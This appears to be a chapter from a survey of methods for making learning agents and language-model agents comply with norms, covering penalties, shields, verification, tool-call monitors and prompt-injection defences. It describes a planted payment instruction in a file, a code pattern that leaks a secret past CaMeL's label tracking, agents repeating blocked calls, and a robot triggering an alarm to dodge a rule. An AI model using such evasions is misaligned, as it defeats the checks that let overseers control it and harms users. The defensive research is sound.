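A developer can teach an agent a norm by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the norm, but has to decide when the penalty applies and how large it should be. Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) automated the first decision with the normative supervisor described earlier. During training, the supervisor used its theorem prover to check each action, and penalized violations instead of blocking them. This is slow because the prover has to run at every step, and it doesn't cover norms with deadlines.

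A restraining bolt uses temporal formulas instead of a prover, and the original version rewards the agent for satisfying them. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows why this can fail for conditional norms. Its example is a small map from the merchant game, with one rock, one tree and one area with bandits. A norm forbids the merchant to cut wood. The merchant gets 50 points for each resource it collects, 100 for each one it sells, and a reward r at every step on which it has not just broken the norm.

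The merchant collects a reward r on every step that it cuts no wood. With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.1, or the merchant earns more reward by cutting the wood than by leaving it. But r must also be below 60.0, or the merchant does best by staying among the bandits for as long as it can. No value of r meets both conditions.

Neufeld and her colleagues therefore reversed the method by penalising violations. In the same example, any penalty above 103.1 makes leaving the wood the better choice, and the merchant no longer gains by delaying.

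### How large a penalty must be

Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 for a delivery and γ = 0.9. A short route takes it through the restricted area without a permit at step 1, and it delivers at step 2. A legal route takes until step 6. With a penalty r for trespassing, the two routes have these values:

Short: 100 × 0.9² − 0.9r = 81 − 0.9r

Legal: 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 53.1

The legal route has the higher value if r is above about 31. If there were no legal route, the robot would do best not to deliver when the penalty is above 90.

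Rare violations need much larger penalties. Suppose a third route delivers at step 4, but with probability p the dispatcher withdraws the permit and the robot trespasses at step 3. The route's value is about 65.6 − 0.729pr, so the legal route is better only if the penalty r is above about 17.1/p. If this happens on one trip in ten, the penalty must be above about 171. If it happens on one trip in 10,000, the penalty must be above about 171,000, while the reward for delivery is 100.

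Nobody can work out the penalties by hand when there are several norms and thousands of possible policies. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) introduced *ordered normative restraining bolts*, which calculate the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

### From norms to penalties

The designer starts by writing a formula for the violation of each norm, rather than for compliance:

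| Kind of norm | Violation formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When β holds, α must hold | F (β ∧ ¬α) | F (restricted ∧ ¬permit) |
| After β, achieve α before δ | F (β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | F (loaded ∧ (¬delivered U closed)) |
| After β, keep α true until δ | F (β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | F (restricted ∧ (¬outside U ¬light)) |

In the last example, the robot must keep a warning light on from the moment it enters the restricted area until it is outside again.

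A policy chooses an action from the current state, but whether the robot violates the norm at closing time depends on whether it picked up a parcel earlier. A program therefore translates each formula into an automaton, a small machine that records the relevant history. The automaton for the delivery deadline has three states: nothing due, delivery due, and violated. Picking up a parcel moves it from "nothing due" to "delivery due", and delivering the parcel moves it back. If the building closes while a delivery is due, the automaton registers a violation and resets so that it can detect the next one. For a norm that requires something to stay true, the automaton returns to its state just before the violation, so the agent is penalized again at every step while the violation continues.

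The learning agent's state then combines its ordinary state with the states of all the automata. This can make the problem much larger. A robot with 1,000 ordinary states and ten three-state automata could have up to about 59 million combined states (1,000 × 3¹⁰).

Each norm also becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is another objective, with a weight of 1. Training maximises the weighted sum of the rewards, so the weight of a norm is the penalty for breaking it.

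To find the weights, a program first calculates the values of every policy that would be best under some choice of weights. It then picks out the policy that best respects the ranking, and solves a linear program for the smallest weights that make this policy better than all the others:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V(π\*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other policy π

Here w lists the weights, V(π) lists the policy's value for each objective, and ε is a small positive margin.

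The number of policies to compare can reach |A|^|S|, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Four actions and 20 states allow about 1.1 trillion policies. The program also uses a form of value iteration, which requires the probabilities of each action's outcomes. So although the agent can learn without a model of its environment, the designer needs one to set the penalties.

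### What the theorems guarantee

Neufeld and colleagues call a policy *maximally compliant* if, from every state, it is optimal for each norm's objective at the same time. Their first theorem is:

*Any maximally compliant policy minimises, for each norm i, the discounted count of violations, E[Σ γᵗvᵢ(t)], where vᵢ(t) is 1 if the agent violates norm i at step t and 0 otherwise.*

This follows almost directly from the definition, since maximising a sum of −1s minimises their number. The second theorem gives a condition under which such a policy exists. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best value achievable for norm i after taking action a in state s. A maximally compliant policy exists if

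⋂ᵢ argmaxₐ Qᵢ(s, a) ≠ ∅ for every state s

Every state must have at least one action that is best for every norm at once. The condition fails for the care robot when the family and the physician make incompatible demands.

The designer uses the ranking to handle such cases, keeping only the policies that are best for the top norm, then only those among them that are best for the next norm, and so on. Neufeld and colleagues prove that at least one policy always remains, and that the remaining policies include every policy that is optimal under the calculated weights.

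Minimising the expected number of violations rules them out only if some policy is certain to avoid them. The minimum is then zero, which leaves no chance of a violation. Otherwise, even the best policy will sometimes break a norm.

Discounting also distorts the count of violations. With γ = 0.9, violations at steps 7 and 8 together count as 0.91, less than one violation now. An optimal policy may therefore commit two violations later to avoid one now, which few legislators would intend.

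A more serious limitation is that the theorems are about the optimal policy, which training may not reach. Q-learning with a table converges on the optimal policy if, among other conditions, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. In practice, training has to stop. In the 2024 work, Neufeld and colleagues judged that the merchant's basic training had converged after 3,000 episodes because the learning curve had been flat for some time. But a curve can also be flat because a rare violation has never occurred during training.

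An agent that learns from penalties also has to break a norm before it can learn it. This is harmless in a simulator, but not when the agent is in use.

Finally, the policy minimises violations of the formulas, but the formulas may not capture what the designer wanted. Suppose a robot is allowed to enter the restricted area during a fire alarm and can set off the alarm itself. If setting off the alarm carries no penalty, the best policy may be to trigger it before each delivery, which violates no formula. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

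### The merchant's penalties

Neufeld and colleagues tested ordered bolts on three sets of norms for the merchant:

| Norms | Calculated penalties | What the trained merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the market before sunset; as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas | 15.5 and 57.5 | Crossed the dangerous area that blocked its way, then avoided another, though the route through it offered more resources |
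| Avoid dangerous areas; if attacked in one, hand over the goods | 2.9 and 67.7 | Handed over its goods in the area it was forced to cross, then avoided the other |
| Do not cut wood; from step 15, cutting is permitted if it carries none | 88.1, cancelled by the permission | Left the first tree, cut the second, then cut no more |

In the first case, the more important norm has the smaller penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns rewards at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, while it loses resources by avoiding danger. A penalty therefore measures how much a norm conflicts with the agent's other incentives, not how important the norm is. If the developers double the price of ore, they may have to recalculate every penalty, even though the norms are the same.

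For the second set of norms, the calculated penalties are over 40 per cent lower than the 2024 paper's penalties of 5 and 120, which were found by trial and error. However, calculating the penalties for the first set took about two and a half hours on one processor core, for a small grid and two norms. The linear program compared policies only from the merchant's starting square, which saved time but means the penalties might be too low for a merchant that starts elsewhere.

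The third case shows that designers can switch a norm on or off by changing its weight, without repeating the most computationally intensive part of the calculation. The theorems do not automatically apply to the result, because values the agent learned under one set of norms may not lead to the best policy under another.

All three cases used tables of values. The researchers consider tables unsuitable for complex environments and leave an extension to neural networks for future work. That extension would weaken the link between the theorems and the trained agent, because deep reinforcement learning is generally not guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

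### Checking the policy that training produced

A verifier can check the finished policy without asking whether it is optimal. A fixed policy gives the agent one action in each state, so only the environment's response is left to chance. The agent and its environment then form a Markov chain, a model with a known probability for each move from one state to the next, and a model checker can calculate the exact probability that a temporal formula holds.

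*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) builds this check into the search for a policy. Its norms have the form "with probability at least λ, Φ holds until Ψ does", such as reaching a goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the norm. It then considers other actions in each state, one state at a time, and accepts a new action if the probability of success from that state stays at or above λ and the policy's value rises.

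Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this procedure ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by any permitted change to a single action. Such a policy is only a local optimum, since changing two actions together might improve it. To escape local optima, the algorithm can sometimes choose an action at random. In one test, a robot on a six-state grid needed at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without entering a hazard. Even with the best setting for random choices, only 42 of 100 runs found the best policy.

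The printed algorithm can also accept a change that violates the norm. Suppose the delivery robot must deliver with probability at least 0.5. It reaches the gate with probability 0.6 and then always delivers. A more profitable action at the gate delivers with probability 0.5. The algorithm accepts this action because it still meets the 0.5 threshold at the gate, but the robot's overall probability of delivering falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The proof wrongly assumes that every accepted change preserves the norm. δ-shields have a similar fault, since the steps they permit can add up to a forbidden risk. Checking the whole final policy from its starting state would expose the problem, and Makarova and Abbas ran such a check in their experiments.

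The method requires the probability of every transition and was tested in two environments, with four and six states. For a frozen policy in a small, well-understood environment, it would be simpler to train the agent in any way and then model-check the policy.

### Neural networks in a closed loop

A neural-network controller usually works with continuous quantities such as speed and distance, so a checker cannot list its states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that much recent work uses reachability analysis instead. The verifier starts with a range of states and calculates a range containing every command the network could give. It then calculates a range containing every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats the process for each step. If none of these ranges includes a forbidden state, no run from the starting range can reach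 one.

The calculated ranges can grow much faster than the real system's. Suppose a controller corrects half of a robot's distance from the centre of a corridor at each step. A robot that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 0.5 metres after one step. But a program that treats the position and the correction as independent adds a position between −1 and 1 to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives a new position anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range extends to almost 58 metres on either side, while the real robot is within a millimetre of the centre. The analysis is still sound, but it can no longer prove that the robot avoids the walls.

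Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, reduce this growth by tracking how the network's output and the system's motion depend on each other across steps. When a range is still too wide, their program, CLIPPER, splits it and examines each piece. These are some of its results:

| System | State variables | Network's hidden layers | Time to prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
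| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 0.5 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 layers of 100 units | 0.7 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 units | 3.5 s |

The cruise-control property is close to a traffic norm. While the car ahead brakes, the controlled car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed in metres per second, or 52 metres at 30 m/s. The proof covers a range of starting positions and speeds, but only the next five seconds. It also assumes that the network receives the true distance and speeds.

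CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold in a standard set of 12 problems, more than any of the five programs it was compared with. None of the programs could handle a quadrotor with 12 state variables or a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, at least in the versions where time advances in steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to extend the range of solvable problems by combining this forward analysis with a backward one.

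The networks in these problems are tiny by current standards. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the annual competition for such tools in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. One system in it, for aircraft collision avoidance, consists of nine networks with 100 hidden units each. They write that verification still cannot be used on the very large networks in many real applications. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons and calls direct verification of planners with millions intractable. It instead has the large network propose a path and a small, verified controller follow it.

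Developers can also choose a kind of network that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that are exactly equivalent to Boolean circuits, which compute with yes-or-no values. When a reachability check fails, the method derives constraints from the failure and patches part of the circuit. Earlier work found that such controllers perform about as well as conventional networks on difficult simulated tasks, including control of a humanoid body. If that also holds for practical tasks, developers would lose little performance by using them.

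### What survives an update

After retraining, these guarantees fare differently:

| Guarantee | What it depends on | After the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt | The rewards, the environment and an optimal policy | Covers the new policy only if that policy is optimal too |
| Model check or reachability proof | The exact policy and a model of the environment | Lapses until someone repeats the check |
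| Shield | The model of what actions do, and the labelling function | Still holds |

The shield's proof, like that of other norm layers, doesn't depend on the policy. But developers often retrain perception together with decision-making. If the labels "person ahead" and "permit valid" come from the network that is learning, an update can undermine the shield's assumptions without any change to the shield. To keep the proof applicable, developers should freeze the component that produces the labels or retest it after every update.

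An agent without a shield can have each new policy checked before adopting it, like the self-rewriting agent discussed earlier. CLIPPER's successful proofs took between half a second and about 14 minutes, which would be fast enough for a robot that updates its policy overnight, but not for one that learns every tenth of a second.

A reachability proof covers runs that begin in a particular range of states, so the robot should switch policies only when it is in that range. For example, a proof for a robot that starts empty at the depot doesn't cover one that switches halfway through a delivery. The robot also has to carry over any duties it has already incurred.

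Another approach is to restrict the updates in advance. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region of parameter values within which every version of a network meets a stated requirement. Suppose a robot's speed is θ times its distance from the nearest person, and the robot must not exceed 1 m/s within 2 metres of anyone. Every θ from 0 to 0.5 is safe, so if retraining produces 0.6, the method changes it to 0.5. A real network has a safe interval for each parameter, and the method moves any parameter outside its interval to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds whatever data or learning method produced the update.

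Their experiments require only average accuracy on an earlier task, which is much weaker than compliance on every trace. They estimate the average from a sample, so the proof also needs a margin for error. With 1,000 test cases, certifying an error rate of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires a calculated worst-case error rate of no more than about 6.1 per cent on the sample.

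The method can in principle handle networks of any size, but its bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider. The safe intervals for the early layers may then shrink until those layers can hardly change. In one experiment with an 18-layer image classifier, the researchers retrained only the final layer after the first task. An agent restricted this way keeps its guarantee but may be unable to learn what it needs.

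*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It certifies a region of parameters around a safe policy, lets the agent learn a new task, and moves the parameters back into the region after each update. The guarantee covers only the original task. A delivery robot that adapts to a second building would remain safe in the first, but the guarantee would not extend to the second, where corridors and restricted areas may differ.

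An outsider who cannot see an agent's parameters may still want evidence that an update stayed within agreed limits. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) provides cryptographic proofs of this that reveal nothing else about the parameters. For GPT-2, an early language model, producing a proof took about six minutes and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The proof shows only that the parameters moved no further than agreed, and even a small change in them can greatly affect the model's behavior in a borderline case. But if an owner had already proved that every network within the agreed distance complies, the two proofs together would let a market's operator accept updates to an agent without inspecting the agent.

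## Agents built on language models

A company can build a customer-service agent without programming its decisions. Developers give a language model a written policy, a list of tools such as `cancel_reservation`, and the customer's message. The model replies with text, and if that text contains a tool call, ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next reply. The policy is only text in that conversation, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

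Older proofs that use model checking need a well-defined transition function, which language-model agents lack, as Tuan and Sanyal (2026) point out in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. A model with frozen parameters is still a fixed program, but its next reply depends on the whole conversation. If its input can hold 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^500,000 possible inputs.

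The Liverpool group's proofs need explicit beliefs, and nobody has established which numbers inside a language model amount to the belief that a customer has confirmed a booking. The norms are also a difficulty because, as *MANTRA* notes, companies write their manuals in ordinary language for people, while an agent's behaviour is a trace of tool calls.

Researchers therefore treat the model as a decision mechanism that may output anything, and try to prove properties of the software around it.

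### Checking each tool call

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) write rules in temporal logic about an agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. Before each call, their software adds the call to the trace so far and checks the rules. It can stop an agent that tries to answer before searching. Like any monitor, it can't decide an "eventually" rule such as G (search → F cite) during the run, so it checks such rules only when the agent has finished.

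Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on made-up procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. In one setting, the software blocked a violating call and returned a warning. This raised the average scores of five models, for example from 0.79 to 0.96 for Gemma-4-31B, and slightly lowered the scores of two that already did well. Ending the run after repeated violations worked less well, because the agent could no longer recover. They also warn that stopping halfway through a real transaction can itself do harm.

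The setting with warnings doesn't guarantee even weak compliance, since an agent can get a blocked call through by repeating it. Agents rarely did this in the tests. A strict block would guarantee weak compliance with every rule that the software can decide from the trace so far.

*Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation, such as when the customer booked. The solver then checks whether the call is consistent with those facts and the policy. If it isn't, the software blocks the call, reports the conflicting statements to the agent, and lets it revise its plan up to three times.

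The evaluation used the airline part of the τ²-bench benchmark, which has 50 tasks and a 1,242-word policy. A second model plays the customer. Adding the solver reduced the share of invalid calls, among the agent's calls that would change the database, from about half to 29 per cent. The agent also made slightly fewer correct calls, and its overall success rate barely changed.

A wrong call can pass this check, even though the solver's logic is sound, if the language model extracts a false fact. A wrong call can also pass when facts are missing, because the solver looks for any values that would permit the call. Suppose a customer may cancel only with insurance, and nobody has established whether this customer is insured. The solver can fill in that the customer is insured, and the cancellation goes through. A safer check would block a call unless the policy permits it for every possible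 value of the missing facts.

### From written policies to formal rules

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline policy. When they simply asked a language model for formal rules, the output had syntax errors and undefined terms. Sending the errors back for repair produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code that left out many essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon produced about 600 lines, which covered about 95 per cent of the policy according to a language model that judged them. But many of its rules were too weak. The rule on cancellations had this form:

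booked_within_24h → may_cancel

This permits cancellation within 24 hours of booking but doesn't forbid it afterwards, so the solver let late cancellations through. The airline's policy lists four grounds for cancelling, and the rule has to state that there are no others:

may_cancel ↔ (booked_within_24h ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ business_class ∨ covered_by_insurance)

People reading the policy assume this without being told. In the end, Winston and colleagues gave the tool more detailed instructions and corrected its output by hand.

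Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such translations fail. Their program splits a policy into clauses and asks a language model to turn each one into a rule that blocks certain tools under a condition from a fixed list. It does this five times and keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produce. Before that vote, a simple checker compares each candidate rule with the list of tools. These are the faults it found:

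| Fault in the candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tools that could satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| It demands the customer's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| It depends on information that the tool doesn't receive | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the system could ever satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It applies to every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
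| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate customers first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. Under that rule, no customer could have been authenticated, and every tool would have stayed blocked. When Yu and colleagues switched off all their checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

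A rule can pass these checks and still have the wrong meaning. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the translated rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. In another case, the airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but allows those passengers to change cabin. The translated rule blocked cabin changes too, as did the rules the researchers had written by hand to measure violations, so comparing the two sets could not reveal the error.

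The program also extracted rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. As with traffic law, a missing rule never causes a check to fail.

Even so, the surviving rules prevented most of the violations that the researchers could measure. The agent ran on Gemma-4-26B, a fairly small model:

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
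|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The policy requires the customer to say yes before any change, and the figures without rules depend on whether one yes can cover several announced changes. If it can, the airline figure falls from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent. The reduction with rules is large under either reading. Just over half of the remaining retail violations concerned two clauses that the program had never translated.

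Other systems use more powerful formal tools. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) checks each action against the history of past events and rules written in Datalog, a logic-based query language. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) compiles policy documents into guard code for each tool. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then a checker and a proof that the checker matches the specification. The proof rules out errors between the specification and the checker, but not between the policy and the specification, where the cancellation and payment rules went wrong.

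Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and consider this step the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, with the right meaning only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the time. Better models may well raise that figure, but someone still has to confirm what each rule means, and mistakes are easy to overlook in a fluent translation.

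### Several monitors and a shield

Some violations can be detected only by combining different kinds of information. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues) gives the example of an agent that organises medical evacuations. An aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may not carry non-medical cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the free-text part of the cargo list, and sends the aircraft. None of these calls is forbidden on its own. To detect the violation, the checking software must store the marking, track the aircraft's position and interpret the cargo list.

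A separate monitor handles each task. The spatial monitor uses a map of both physical places and computer systems, so it can check where an aircraft may fly and where a patient's record could travel. The temporal monitor checks whether the required permissions came beforehand and were recent enough. The semantic monitor examines text. Before carrying out a call, the software applies the call's effects to a copy of the simulated world and combines the three monitors' verdicts. It proceeds only if the result is acceptable.

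Of nine scripted attacks, each of the three monitors missed seven when used alone, the best pair missed three, and all three together missed none. A simpler filter that judged each call without any history missed six and blocked a third of the harmless runs.

The main experiment used a scripted planner that had to deliver a patient's record quickly and didn't know the rules on sharing it. A smaller one used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small language model, sometimes with a planted instruction to break the rules:

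| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted planner: runs with a violation (of 400) | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted planner: records delivered | 100% | 85.0% |
| Language model, planted instruction: runs with a violation | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Language model, no planted instruction: runs with a violation | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The planner could reach no permitted destination for the undelivered records, so the shield correctly stopped them. If the monitors are correct and check every relevant call, the design guarantees zero violations, and the experiment mainly tests whether the implementation is correct. Such tests are worth running, since randomly generated scenarios exposed a bug that made the shield refuse all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot grant itself the permissions it needs.

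Kekatos and colleagues call this a shield, but it checks only one step ahead, unlike shields that developers compute in advance. This is enough because all the rules are prohibitions on actions. However, the system cannot express duties. For example, the evacuation policy requires urgent casualties to leave within an hour, but the formal version forbids the agent from launching an aircraft for an urgent casualty unless someone reported the casualty within the past hour. An agent that is late therefore complies by leaving the casualty where they are.

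### Norms about what text means

The semantic monitor in that system searches for words on a fixed list, and its designers acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat it. They therefore mark its verdicts as presumptions, which the software can pass to a human operator. This is sensible, because otherwise someone could mistake a guess for a proven result.

Many norms for language-model agents concern what the agent writes. Tuan and Sanyal give the example of a bank's agent that must never tell customers it has reported them as suspicious. The agent can break this norm in one sentence, without calling any tool. Yu and colleagues leave such norms out, and this affects their results. In one set of travel tasks, four of the five planted instructions that still succeeded only asked the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply.

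Developers could treat sending a message as a tool call and check each call first. The check would need a labelling function for "this message reveals the report", but no exact definition covers every hint a sentence can contain. A classifier can estimate the label, in which case the proof depends on the classifier's error rate.

Some norms about text have a formal part that software can check. Elkoussy and Perez wanted agents to answer questions about code only from files they had read. Their rule requires every file path, name and number in the answer to have appeared earlier in a tool's output. In 1,917 runs, the rule accepted 20.9 per cent of the answers, while a language model that judged whether the evidence supported each claim accepted 6.4 per cent. The rule can accept an answer that uses the right names but makes a false statement about them, and it automatically accepts a refusal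 that mentions no names.

For the most sensitive topics, a company could restrict the agent to replies that its lawyers have approved. This lets the lawyers examine every possible message but makes the agent less helpful.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and the file also contains an instruction to send money to someone else. The agent may follow that instruction, because the user's request and the file reach the model as text in the same conversation. This is called prompt injection. AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, includes such a task.

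CaMeL, a design from 2025, builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two language models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program, which in this case might be:

```
text = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
bill = extract(text, "recipient and amount")
send_money(bill.recipient, bill.amount)
```

The function `extract` calls a quarantined model, which reads the file but can't use any tools. The program is written before this model reads the file, so the planted sentence can't add a second payment, but it could still make the model return the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may receive it (*SPA*, 2026), and checks these labels before each tool call. If the policy requires that account numbers come from the user or from past payments, CaMeL blocks the transfer whatever number the model returned.

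It also blocks a genuine bill from a new supplier, whose account number appears only in the file. The effect of such blocking varies with the type of work. When Yu and colleagues enforced similar rules with their own system, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent in banking, and from 90.5 to 14.3 per cent in a workplace chat system, where people often ask an agent to act on links and names it finds in messages. They report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks in its main test, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

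Some data-flow rules can't be expressed as norms about a single trace. A trace in which an agent writes "you can afford this" to a shop doesn't show whether the user's secret bank balance influenced the message. Checking this requires comparing two runs that differ only in the balance. Noninterference requires the message to be the same in both runs, and Elkoussy and Perez note that their temporal logic can't express this requirement.

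Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL doesn't fully achieve it. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. The following program, a version of a classic example, gets around this:

```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

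If the balance is high, the third line sets `tmp` to False and marks it as secret. The program then skips the fourth line, so `rich` stays True and unmarked. CaMeL therefore lets the email go out, which reveals that the balance is high, because no email goes out when it is low. A second leak occurs because ordinary software outside CaMeL's tracking restarts a program that the policy has blocked. Whether the policy blocks the program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

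Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They proved noninterference for all programs in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. Roughly, the theorem states:

*If two runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs have the same probabilities, apart from differences in whether a run finishes.*

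The same holds with "untrusted" and "trusted" in place of "secret" and "public". A computer has checked the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. Developers sometimes need to let an agent act on untrusted data, and they can do this with an explicit command that provably doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. With the checks on, CaMeL completed half as many. The two failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that labels follow the data but not that a bank's policy forbids every harmful use of that data.

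FIDES, a related system, gives the planning model's whole context one label that combines the labels of everything the model has seen. After an agent reads a single untrusted web page, everything it does next may count as untrusted, and *APPA* (2026) points out that the agent can then get stuck. *APPA* lets the agent read such pages in a separate branch that can return only data of a fixed form. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's programs use a subset of Python whose flexible features make data flows hard to check before a program runs.

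### Certification by simulation

A company can also test the whole agent before deployment, including what it says to customers. Tuan and Sanyal generate test scenarios from a formal description of an industry and its regulations. An agent that does well enough receives a certificate for a defined set of actions, subjects and rules. They say that simulation provides statistical evidence, not formal guarantees.

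The pilot study generated 1,800 scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, and compared them with 125 legal requirements. The scenarios covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements, so more than half had no test. A common method based on invented customer types covered 33.1 per cent. The study found no statistically significant advantage over simply asking a language model for scenarios. If an agent passed 1,800 randomly chosen scenarios, we could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in similar situations was below about 1 in 600. That bound doesn't apply to customers who try to deceive the agent, because they don't choose situations at random.

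Simulation can find faults that a proof would miss. A bank in Vietnam was trying out an agent that checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. Simulation showed that the agent missed two matches because a conversion rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A norm layer that forbade accounts for anyone on the list would have let both customers through if it had used the same name-matching software.

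A certificate applies to one version of an agent, so a new model needs new tests. Rules enforced at the tools can stay in place. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemma with Llama-3.3-70B, the same ten airline rules cut the share of database changes that were violations from 86.9 to 7.1 per cent. The rules also blocked so many calls that the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. It completed 117 tasks, at least 89 of them without changing anything, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would serve customers who are entitled to a change.

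The evidence on whether agents remain useful under enforcement is still limited. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which the software blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Yu and colleagues later reported much better results. Their agents completed 47.6 per cent of airline tasks without a measured violation, compared with 32.4 per cent without the rules. The survey gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating on a standard scale for certainty of evidence, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow fields.
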